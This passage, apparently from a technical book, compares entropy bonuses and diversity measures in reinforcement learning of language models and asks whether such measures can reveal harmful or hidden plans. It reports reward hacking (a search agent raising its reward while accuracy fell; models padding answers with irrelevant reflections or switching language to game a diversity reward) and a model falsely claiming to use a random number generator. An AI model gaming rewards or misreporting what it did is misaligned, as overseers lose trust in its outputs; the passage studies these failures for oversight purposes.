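| Verma | Qwen3-4B search agent | Not given | Incoherent output at the larger setting, no lasting stability at the smaller one |

The number puzzle is Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 2.5% of these puzzles, so the rough limit on α was about 0.0013. Training without a bonus raised its accuracy to 64.1%, so the run that finished 64.1 points lower ended with zero accuracy. Hu and colleagues' result at 0.05 is an *entropy explosion*, the opposite of entropy collapse.

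At a limit of 64.1%, the same calculation would permit an α of 0.034, about 25 times the starting value. A constant coefficient low enough to be safe at first may therefore be too weak to hold entropy up later. Verma similarly argues that a constant bonus fails because the pressure toward collapse changes during training while the bonus does not. The evidence is weaker than the argument because it comes from single runs without stated coefficients. The book also describes the smaller setting inconsistently, as a return to collapse in one place and a slower explosion in another.

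#### Answer length and the tail of the vocabulary

Huang and colleagues' length experiment varied the maximum number of tokens allowed, not the number the model used. A model that finishes in 600 tokens gains no extra opportunities for error when the limit rises from 2,048 to 4,096. The experiment supports the claim that bonuses do worse when the token limit is higher, but it does not measure the error rate per token.

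The tests also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 70% of the probability. This excludes most unsuitable tokens, unless the entropy bonus has flattened the distribution enough to bring them into that 70%. At mild coefficients, the compounding errors would therefore cause harm mainly in training, where the model sampled from the whole distribution. An unsuitable token sampled in training can spoil a good answer, and the model then learns from the wrong reward.

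Hu and colleagues tested the role of unsuitable tokens more directly by training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in three ways. Accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, was 57.92% with no bonus, 53.23% with a bonus over the whole vocabulary, and 58.13% with the same bonus restricted to the likely tokens. Excluding the unlikely tokens therefore prevented the drop in accuracy, but the result was only 0.21 percentage points better than with no bonus.

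This is the best evidence for the explanation, but it is limited. Each AIME24 problem is worth 3.3 points, and Hu and colleagues did not repeat training with different random seeds. Eight graded attempts at each of 30 problems also cannot average 53.23% or 58.13%, so the number of attempts probably varied.

Hu and colleagues also give a proof that the entropy objective attaches large factors to unlikely tokens, and that the total of these factors grows with the size of the vocabulary and the length of the answer. They acknowledge, however, that the actual update multiplies each factor by a term that is usually tiny for those tokens. The proof therefore shows which tokens the objective puts pressure on, but gives little information about how quickly the probabilities change.

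### Slowing the tokens that cause collapse

Cui and colleagues avoid the bonus altogether and act on the tokens that lower entropy most. For each token in a training batch, they multiply the amount by which its log-probability exceeds the average by the amount by which its advantage exceeds the average. The mean of these products is the covariance in the formula above. Their two methods then treat the tokens with high products differently:

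- *Clip-Cov* picks a small random share of them and leaves them out of the update.
- *KL-Cov* keeps the tokens with the highest products in the update, but adds a penalty for changing the model's probabilities there.

The published settings affect very few tokens, about 0.02% for Clip-Cov and 0.2% for KL-Cov. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page in the documentation of the verl training library, gives the results on seven mathematics benchmarks. With KL-Cov, entropy stayed more than ten times as high as with plain GRPO once the latter had levelled off. Average accuracy rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for a model with 7 billion parameters and from 45.8% to 52.2% for one with 32 billion. Clip-Cov reached 40.4% and 50.3%. (These are the reported averages, and simple means of the seven scores differ from them by up to 1.3 points.)

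Other teams have had mixed results. Hu and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B with both methods, and each averaged 39.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 41.2% for plain GRPO. Huang and colleagues found that KL-Cov raised scores on mathematics and Countdown by 0.3 to 2.4 points, but they penalized 20% of tokens, about a hundred times the published share.

Clip-Cov also worked for Verma's search agent after two attempts with a bonus had failed. A third attempt had used *Clip-Higher*, which lets the probability of rare tokens rise further in a single update, but it only delayed the collapse. With Clip-Cov, entropy rose and fell by smaller and smaller amounts, then drifted from about 0.73 to 0.64 nats by step 750. That version also had a revised reward, so the improvement may not be due to Clip-Cov alone.

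The search agent's accuracy is harder to assess. It answered 66.7% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, but the sample had only about 36 questions. Two later tests with 500 questions gave 55.6% and 44.0%, and Verma had not resolved the difference.

### A bonus for plausible tokens only

Huang and colleagues keep the entropy bonus but apply it only to tokens that the model already considers plausible. Their method, *trust-region entropy* (TRE), works as follows at each step of an answer:

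1. Select the most likely tokens, either a fixed number of them (two in the main tests) or the smallest set whose probabilities add up to 99%.
2. Rescale the probabilities of the selected tokens so that they add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy of this smaller distribution.
4. Multiply it by log(vocabulary size)/log(number of selected tokens), so that the largest possible bonus is the same as for the whole vocabulary.
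5. Add the result to the training objective with a coefficient of 0.001.

If a single token holds 99% of the probability, the second version selects only that token and gives no bonus. The model can then concentrate its probability on one token where only one continuation makes sense, and it is never rewarded for shifting probability to unsuitable tokens.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The limit was 8,192 tokens for the mathematics problems and 512 for Countdown.

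| Method | Mathematics, 1.5B model | Countdown, 1.5B model | Mathematics, 7B model | Countdown, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no bonus | 57.0 | 64.1 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| Ordinary bonus, 0.001 | 56.6 | 63.2 | 73.7 | 72.6 |
| KL-Cov | 58.2 | 66.5 | 73.8 | 73.4 |
| TRE, two tokens | 58.3 | 66.3 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| TRE, 99% of probability | 58.3 | 67.0 | 74.3 | 75.3 |

The ordinary bonus changed accuracy by less than a point in each case, too little to call a benefit or a harm without repeated training runs. TRE's gains are 2 to 3 points on Countdown and about 1 point on mathematics.

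Part of the gain may come from a stronger bonus on the plausible tokens. With two tokens selected, step 4 multiplies their entropy by about 17, so the effective coefficient is 0.017 instead of 0.001. An ordinary bonus of that size would probably have destroyed the model, so excluding the other tokens at least makes a stronger bonus possible. Selecting more tokens reduced the benefit. On Countdown, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 66.3% with two tokens to 65.0% with ten, and from 67.0% to 65.7% when the threshold rose from 99% to 99.9%.

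Both versions kept the model less certain than plain PPO did. With plain PPO, the average probability of the most likely token reached about 0.99 on mathematics and Countdown. On Countdown, the two-token version lowered this probability too far, to about 0.67 midway through training. A bonus on exactly two tokens is highest when they are equally likely, even if one of them is a wrong digit. The 99% version was steadier and settled at about 0.9. Huang and colleagues have not tested TRE on models above 7 billion parameters or on very long answers.

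### Varied solutions from confident tokens

Long reasoning needs several different approaches to a problem, but each approach has to be coherent from start to finish. Hu and colleagues therefore move the variety from single tokens to whole solutions. Their method, *Info-GRPO*, is based on the mutual information between a random number z and the solution τ:

I(τ; z) = H(τ) − H(τ|z).

This is high when solutions vary overall but each value of z leads to a predictable one. Training proceeds in four steps:

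1. The model writes eight answers to the original problem.
2. It writes eight more with a short line added to the prompt that names a random seed z, for example a number from 1 to 10.
3. GRPO computes the advantages across all 16 answers.
4. The objective adds a small bonus for entropy on the original prompt and a penalty, twice as large, for entropy on the prompts with a seed.

After training, users give the model the original prompt without a seed. The penalty's coefficient was 0.005, twice the bonus's 0.0025, so the method mostly lowers entropy.

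Hu and colleagues trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The average score over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 45.0% with plain GRPO to 49.1% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 62.5% to 66.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and from 58.7% to 61.6% for a similar model based on Llama. The average for Qwen2.5-7B rose only from 41.2% to 41.4%. Hu and colleagues suggest that this model could not produce enough valid solutions for variety to help.

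Two further tests indicate which parts of the method matter. Adding seeds to the prompts without the entropy terms lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average from 45.0% to 42.2%. Giving the bonus and the penalty equal weight, as in the formula for mutual information, made training unstable and lowered the DeepSeek-Qwen model's AIME24 score to 52.5%, below the 57.9% of plain GRPO. No test held the seed fixed while keeping the penalty, so some of the improvement could come from lower entropy alone. All results come from one training run per configuration, with answers of up to 8,192 tokens.

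Info-GRPO also weakens the claim that models stop improving because they run out of token entropy. Entropy fell faster under Info-GRPO than under plain GRPO, yet the model earned more reward. In its inventors' tests, KL-Cov also improved on GRPO, but kept entropy much higher. A developer therefore cannot tell from average token entropy alone whether a model is still exploring useful alternatives.

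### Runs in which a bonus helped

An ordinary entropy bonus had its most direct successes in Huang and colleagues' tests with short answers. It improved results on mathematics with a limit of 512 tokens, and the mildest bonus clearly improved results on Countdown with a limit of 32. These limits made both tasks harder by leaving the model little room to reason, and its accuracy without a bonus rose steadily as the limit increased. The benefit of the bonus had disappeared by the time the model reached its best performance.

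An entropy bonus can also work when its coefficient adjusts to the model's entropy. Hu and colleagues trained three models with the method used for Skywork-OR1, an earlier reasoning model. The method steers entropy toward a target, which they set at 0.2 nats. Compared with plain GRPO, the average score was 2.9 points higher for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 1.0 point higher for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, but 0.8 points lower for Qwen2.5-7B. Adjusting the coefficient addresses part of Verma's objection, which applies to a constant coefficient. SAC's automatic temperature follows the same principle in simulated robots.

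*Reasoning with Exploration* uses entropy more gently. It adds a term to each token's advantage based on the entropy at that token. The term is limited in size and gradients do not flow through it, so it gives more credit to choices made at uncertain tokens, such as "because" or "however", without directly rewarding the model for spreading probability over the vocabulary. The paper reports that the method is effective and encourages longer and deeper chains of reasoning.

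These runs show that entropy bonuses can work in language models, contrary to the claim that they always fail. They support using a mild or adjustable bonus, preferably one that ignores unsuitable tokens. Most gains are a few percentage points, and the studies rarely repeat training, so the ranking of the methods could easily change.

### What accuracy leaves out

All of these experiments measure how well models solve problems or how much they explore. Cui and colleagues chose tasks with checkable answers partly to avoid reward hacking, and Hu and colleagues did so to exclude unreliable reward models. Their results can show whether a method holds entropy steady and whether the model learns more, but not whether the model behaves safely when a reward is wrong.

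Huang and colleagues included one task with a learned reward, in which models wrote general-purpose answers for a reward model to score. TRE with the 99% threshold raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 3.24 to 3.88, near the top of the reward model's range of −3.5 to 4.0. Better exploration may have led the model to better answers or to answers that exploit the reward model. Huang and colleagues treated the score as the true objective and set reward hacking aside, so their results cannot distinguish the two.

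Verma reports a clear case of such exploitation, in which the training reward rose for 1,302 steps while the search agent's accuracy fell. The reward gave credit for behaviour such as searching as well as for correct answers. Verma's remedy was to make the credit for behaviour depend on whether the answer was correct, which changes the reward and does not involve entropy.

Entropy collapse may still matter for oversight. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that models with more severe collapse are also more poorly calibrated, meaning their confidence is a worse guide to whether they are right. People who use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check would then be more likely to check the wrong ones. This finding is a correlation and does not establish that raising entropy restores calibration.

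Measured entropy is very weak evidence about whether an agent has a hidden aim. Verma's collapsed agent, at 0.070 nats per token, would still have about 100 bits of entropy in an output of 1,000 tokens, and the stabilized agent, at 0.64 nats, would have about 920. As in the earlier example with variable names, either amount could come entirely from harmless choices of wording.

Info-GRPO rewards a link between a seed z and the model's choice of solution, the kind of link that Pfau and Irving want to rule out. There is no hidden channel in this case, because the developers choose the seed and it is visible in the prompt.

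## Measurement studies: wording, meaning and internal states

Token entropy does not distinguish a change of wording from a change of plan. Researchers have developed measures that are closer to the content of an answer, such as the entropy of its meaning or the spread of the model's internal activations. Most wanted to detect errors or help a model explore, but their measures could also replace token entropy as a check on safety. For that purpose, the main question is whether a measure can rise while the rate of harm stays the same.

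Suppose a team asks a model ten times how to fix a program, and some of its plans contain a hidden flaw. The table gives the entropy, in nats, of four possible sets of answers, counting each answer as one tenth of the total.

| Ten answers | Entropy of wording | Entropy of meaning | Flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flawed plan in ten wordings | 2.30 | 0 | 100% |
| One flawed and one sound plan, five identical copies of each | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% |
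| The same two plans, each in five wordings | 2.30 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Ten different plans with the same flaw | 2.30 | 2.30 | 100% |

Entropy of wording is the same for three of these sets. Entropy of meaning shows that the first model always recommends the same plan in different words, but it is highest for the last set, in which every plan is flawed. Measuring meaning stops paraphrases from raising the entropy, but variety unrelated to harm still raises it.

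### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set out to detect *confabulations*, answers that are wrong and arbitrary. An arbitrary answer changes with the random seed. For example, a model asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets might name the correct variant in one run and a different variant in the next.

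Their measure takes three steps to compute:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, changing only the random seed. The main experiments used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each *entails* the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. The question counts as context, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" match as answers to a question about France's capital. Another language model, GPT-3.5, made these judgments.
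3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group c, and compute the entropy over the groups:

SE = −Σ_c P(c) log P(c), with P(c) = Σ_{s in c} P(s).

In practice, Farquhar and colleagues average each answer's log-probability over its length and rescale the group totals to add up to 1. A simpler version ignores the probabilities and uses each group's share of the answers. For example, if seven of ten answers share one meaning, two share another and one stands alone, the entropy is 0.80 nats. The simpler version performed about as well as the full one and needs only the text of the answers. Neither version uses the model's hidden activations.

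The main tests covered five sets of questions and six open models. The score was the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy, which groups outputs by meaning, scored 0.790 on average, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over token sequences and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's final hidden state to predict whether an answer was correct. The classifier did worse on questions unlike those it had been trained on.

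In these tests, high semantic entropy is a warning sign, whereas an entropy bonus rewards high entropy. The two are compatible because a factual question usually has one right answer, while a request for advice may have many. A semantic entropy of 1 nat, for example, is therefore neither safe nor unsafe in itself. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address models whose training makes them systematically dangerous or misleading. The model that always recommends the same flawed plan has a semantic entropy of zero, so the detector would rate its answer as reliable.

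#### Errors in grouping

The result depends on which differences in wording count as differences in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in one answer and to 1 October 1998 in two others. The grouping step separated the year from the full date, so the method wrongly reported a confabulation. The entropy calculated from each group's share of the three answers is 0.64 nats, although the answers agree.

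The opposite error matters more for safety. Suppose two programs differ only in whether they check their inputs, and the judge puts both in one group because they solve the same task in the same way. A model could then switch from always writing the flawed program to writing each half the time without changing its semantic entropy. The judge is more likely to make this error when the flaw is subtler.

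Long answers are harder to group by meaning because they contain many claims. Farquhar and colleagues tested biographies written by GPT-4 by dividing them into 150 factual claims about 21 people. A language model wrote questions that each claim might answer, and GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. This method works for errors in single facts, but it would not reveal harm from a combination of individually harmless steps, one of the cases that Pfau and Irving raised in defence of their threat analysis.

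### Rewarding differences in meaning

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, made variety of meaning part of the training reward. In their method, *Darling*, the model writes eight answers to each prompt, and a classifier judges which mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other seven that differ from it in meaning. The method rescales this share to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the answer's quality score, and uses the product as the reward in a modified GRPO.

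Two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, were trained on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, using a reward model to score quality. The table shows the average number of distinct meanings among a model's answers to a prompt, the share of four-word sequences that are distinct, and how often a judge model preferred the model's answers over a fixed competitor's.

| Model | Training | Distinct meanings | Distinct four-word sequences | Preferred |
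|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None added | 5.28 | 93.9% | 31.9% |
| 8B | GRPO | 2.08 | 92.8% | 48.7% |
| 8B | Darling | 5.49 | 96.0% | 55.2% |
| 70B | None added | 2.95 | 91.7% | 44.6% |
| 70B | GRPO | 2.31 | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| 70B | Darling | 4.26 | 95.3% | 80.4% |

In the smaller model, GRPO reduced the number of distinct meanings by 61% but hardly changed the variety of wording. In the larger one, the number of meanings fell while wording became more varied. These results show that variety of wording can be a poor guide to variety of meaning, although they measure wording by counting four-word sequences, which is not the same as computing token entropy.

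Darling also outperformed GRPO in mathematics. Averaged over four sets of competition problems, it raised the share solved on a single attempt by 3.5 percentage points for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 1.9 points for one with 14 billion. With 128 attempts per problem, the gains were 7.6 and 10.2 points. Part of the method's success comes from removing GRPO's division of advantages by their standard deviation. When Li and colleagues kept this division, the 8-billion-parameter model produced 3.35 distinct meanings instead of 5.49. Removing the division without adding the diversity reward gave only 2.28.

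#### When the measure becomes the target

The classifier for general prompts agreed with people on 78% of held-out pairs. The benchmark that counts distinct meanings uses another classifier trained on the same collection of human judgments, so the two may share errors that training could exploit. The higher preference scores suggest that Darling did more than exploit such errors, but they do not show how much of the increase in distinct meanings is real.

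In one published example, the 70-billion-parameter model was asked to pick a number between 1 and 100. Before training with Darling, it answered 53 four times. After training, it answered 53 twice and gave two other numbers once each. Three of these later answers also included a claim to have used a cryptographically strong random number generator, which is almost certainly false because the described setup includes no such tool. Li and colleagues present the varied explanations as a sign of diversity, but the example also shows that answers can become more varied in meaning without becoming more truthful. It is unclear whether the diversity reward or the reward model encouraged the claims about the generator.

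A reward for varied wording led to more obvious exploitation. Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of the four-word sequences that appear in only one of the eight answers. In mathematics, the model often switched to another language or added reflections on the problem's difficulty. In one example, it followed its final answer with several paragraphs on the difficulty and what it had learned. The 4-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy was 22.5% with this reward, 23.4% with no diversity reward and 26.9% with Darling.

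#### What the reward does to equally good plans

Suppose seven of eight answers propose the same flawed plan, one proposes a sound plan, and all eight receive the same quality score. Before rescaling, each flawed answer has a diversity of 1/7 and the sound one has a diversity of 1. Training therefore favours the sound plan until the two plans are equally common. A bonus for token entropy would hardly exert this pressure.

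Like outcome entropy, however, the reward does not depend on whether a plan is harmful. Eight answers with eight different flawed plans all receive the full diversity reward. If the classifier cannot distinguish the flawed version of a plan from the sound one, the reward does not affect the choice between them.

Training methods can also either favor or discourage variation in meaning. Li and colleagues cite SEED-GRPO, which uses semantic entropy to give less weight to solutions about which the model is uncertain, whereas Darling gives more weight to answers that differ from the rest.

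### Effective rank: spread within one answer

Internal-distribution measures look at what happens before the model produces a token. At each step, a language model computes a *hidden state*, a list of typically thousands of numbers, and its output layer turns the last such list into token probabilities. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning*, measure how widely these states spread over the course of an answer. (They are not the team behind TRE.)

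They put the final hidden states of an answer into a matrix, with one row per token, and compute its *singular values* σ_j, which measure how far the states extend in each of several perpendicular directions. The *effective rank* is

ER = exp( −Σ_j p_j log p_j ), with p_j = σ_j / Σ_k σ_k.

The effective rank is the exponential of an entropy computed over directions instead of tokens. If the states extend equally in four directions, the effective rank is 4. If the four directions have shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, it is 1.18, so the states lie almost entirely along one line.

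Huang and colleagues compute effective rank either over the tokens of one answer or over the average states of answers to many different questions, so it does not compare different answers to the same question. A model that writes the same flawed program every time has zero token entropy, but the program's effective rank can still be high if its parts differ enough from one another.

Two further measures track how the effective rank changes as the model writes. Both compare the effective rank at regular checkpoints, every 40 tokens in the main experiments, with its average over all earlier checkpoints. For example, if the values are 2, 4 and 6, the second exceeds the earlier average by 2 and the third by 3. The *velocity* is the average of these differences, here 2.5, and the *acceleration* is the average change from one difference to the next, here 1.

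#### What the correlation establishes

Researchers often describe training as a trade-off between exploration (trying new approaches) and exploitation (refining those that work). Huang and colleagues use effective rank as a measure of exploration and its velocity as a measure of exploitation. They find almost no correlation between the two measures and conclude that the trade-off is largely an artifact of measuring tokens.

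They are right that the usual token measures cannot vary independently. If exploration means token entropy and exploitation means the average log-probability of the sampled tokens, one is on average exactly the negative of the other. But the near-zero correlation is between two hidden-state measures, so it does not show how closely either agrees with token entropy. Calling velocity "exploitation" is also an interpretation. Their proof that neither measure determines the other is a weaker result than the near-zero correlation, since two quantities can be strongly correlated without one determining the other.

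Training runs suggest that effective rank and token entropy can diverge. During GRPO training on 8,000 mathematics problems, the effective rank of answers rose in a Qwen model and fell in a Llama model, although both models improved. Token entropy usually falls in this kind of training, so the two measures probably moved in opposite directions in the Qwen run. Wrong answers often had a higher effective rank and velocity than correct ones, while correct answers had a higher acceleration. An answer that moves through unrelated ideas can have a high effective rank without getting closer to a solution.

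#### A bonus based on hidden states

Huang and colleagues used these measures in a training method called VERL, which shares its name with the training library it is built on. VERL adds a bonus to an answer's advantage when its effective rank or velocity exceeds the recent average, and uses acceleration to set the balance between the two. The bonus is never negative and is at most half the size of the original advantage, so it can weaken the correction a wrong answer receives but cannot make that answer favoured. In the earlier GRPO example, the bonus could raise a wrong answer's advantage from −0.58 to −0.29.

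VERL raised average accuracy on 15 mathematics benchmarks from 41.4% to 43.4% for the Llama model and from 57.7% to 59.8% for the Qwen model, compared with GRPO alone. The largest gain that Huang and colleagues highlight is 21.4 points, from 14.3% to 35.7%, on one set of Chinese university entrance questions. All the scores listed there are multiples of one fourteenth, so the gain appears to be three questions out of 14. The Qwen model had scored 42.9% on the same questions before any reinforcement learning. The averages are better evidence, and they show a modest improvement in solving problems.

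### Novelty compared with other answers

Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use hidden states to compare several answers to the same prompt, which effective rank as Huang and colleagues use it does not do. They average the final hidden state over all the tokens of an answer and compress the result to a vector h of 512 numbers. The novelty of an answer is then

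h^T Σ^(−1) h, with Σ = λI + Σ_j h_j h_j^T,

where the sum runs over the answers used for comparison, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. The matrix Σ records which directions those answers cover and how heavily. An answer scores low if its vector points in a direction that many others already cover, and high if it points in a new one.

One use is to choose which answers to check. The method samples a large pool, picks one answer at random, and then repeatedly adds the answer that is most novel relative to those already chosen. For a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, this improved efficiency, measured by the number of answers checked before finding a correct one, by more than 50% on four sets of mathematics and coding tasks. The model still has to generate the whole pool, so the method reduces checking but not computation. An auditor with limited time could use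 the same procedure to pick varied answers to inspect, but it would help only if harmful answers have distinctive hidden states.

Tuyls and colleagues also use the novelty score in training, where they multiply it by a coefficient and add it to the reward for a correct answer. On a set of competition problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way did as well with 80 attempts per problem as a GRPO-trained model did with 256. Unlike Darling, which multiplies quality by diversity, this method adds the two, so a wrong answer can still earn the novelty bonus.

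#### How much rewording counts as new

In training, the comparison group includes the answer itself, so novelty always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose again that seven of eight answers propose one plan and the eighth proposes another. Suppose also that the seven answers have identical hidden-state vectors, the eighth answer's vector is at right angles to them, and every vector has length 1. With λ = 0.01, the seven answers score 0.14 each and the eighth scores 0.99, almost the same values that Darling's diversity measure gives.

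But paraphrases rarely have identical hidden states. Suppose the cosine similarity between any two of the seven paraphrases' vectors is 0.91, where 1 would mean the same direction, and all eight vectors have a squared length of 1.1. At λ = 0.01, each paraphrase now scores 0.92, nearly as high as the answer with a different plan. At λ = 1, each paraphrase scores 0.20 and the other answer scores 0.52. λ therefore determines how large a difference must be before it counts, as the grouping rule does in semantic entropy. But λ applies to every difference in the hidden states, whether it comes from the plan, the language, the tone or the length of the answer.

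### Comparing the measures on harm

Hidden-state measures can also change when the model's output does not. Multiplying one coordinate of the final hidden state by ten and dividing the matching output-layer weights by ten leaves all token probabilities unchanged, so the model does the same amount of harm. But this rescaling changes the singular values and therefore the effective rank, and it generally changes the novelty score too. The problem resembles the earlier one with continuous actions, where the entropy of a torque depended on its unit of measurement.

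Training does not directly push a model to rescale itself in this way, because VERL treats the bonus as a fixed number for each sampled answer and does not adjust the weights to increase it. Instead, training makes answers with widely spread hidden states more likely. A model might most easily produce such answers by covering more topics or changing style partway through, much as the model rewarded for varied wording added irrelevant reflections. The published results measure accuracy on mathematics and coding, so they cannot show whether this kind of training affects harm.

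The table shows whether each measure can rise while harm stays fixed, and what it requires beyond ordinary sampling or training.

| Measure | How it can rise without a change in harm | Additional work |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Synonyms and variable names | Very little, since the model already computes the probabilities |
| Semantic entropy | More plans with the same flaw, or groups split over irrelevant details | Ten answers per question and up to 90 entailment judgments |
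| Darling's diversity | More plans with the same flaw, or errors in the classifier | Comparisons among the eight answers to each prompt |
| Effective rank | More topics in one answer, or rescaled activations | Access to hidden states, and singular values at each checkpoint |
| Novelty of hidden states | Changes of style, language or length, or rescaled activations | Access to hidden states, and a large pool of answers if used for selection |

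The figure of 90 applies when all ten answers differ in meaning. Each new answer must then be compared with one member of every existing group, which makes 45 pairs, each judged in both directions. If all ten answers mean the same thing, 18 judgments are enough.

Every measure in the table can therefore rise while harm stays fixed, but for different reasons. The measures based on meaning ignore paraphrases when the grouping is right, and people can read the groups and correct mistakes. It is harder to check whether two hidden states reflect different plans or only different styles. Hidden states may contain information that the text does not reveal, but their total spread does not isolate the part that concerns harm.

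### Estimating the distribution over whole solutions

An auditor would most like to know the model's implicit distribution over whole solutions, but can only estimate it by sampling. Entropy computed from each plan's share of ten answers cannot exceed ln 10, or 2.30 nats, even if the model chooses evenly among a thousand plans. A plan that the model proposes 5% of the time has a 60% chance of being absent from ten answers, and one that it proposes 1% of the time has a 90% chance of being absent. One needs about 300 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing the rarer plan at least once. Common sampling settings make rare plans even harder to detect by excluding unlikely tokens. Farquhar and colleagues, for instance, restricted sampling at each step to the 50 most likely tokens, and then to the smallest set of those that held 90% of the probability.

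Mathematics benchmarks often report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Li and colleagues estimate it from n = 256 sampled answers, c of which are correct, as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. If c instead counts harmful answers, the same formula estimates the chance of at least one harmful answer in k attempts. For a model that does harm 1% of the time, that chance is about 72% in 128 independent attempts. Unlike the measures of spread, this number cannot rise in expectation unless the model does harm more often. It does require someone, or some test, to recognize a harmful answer. For programs, one could group answers by what they do when run, and Li and colleagues mention earlier work that treats two programs as equivalent if they give the same output on every test input. A flaw that no test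 input triggers would still go uncounted.
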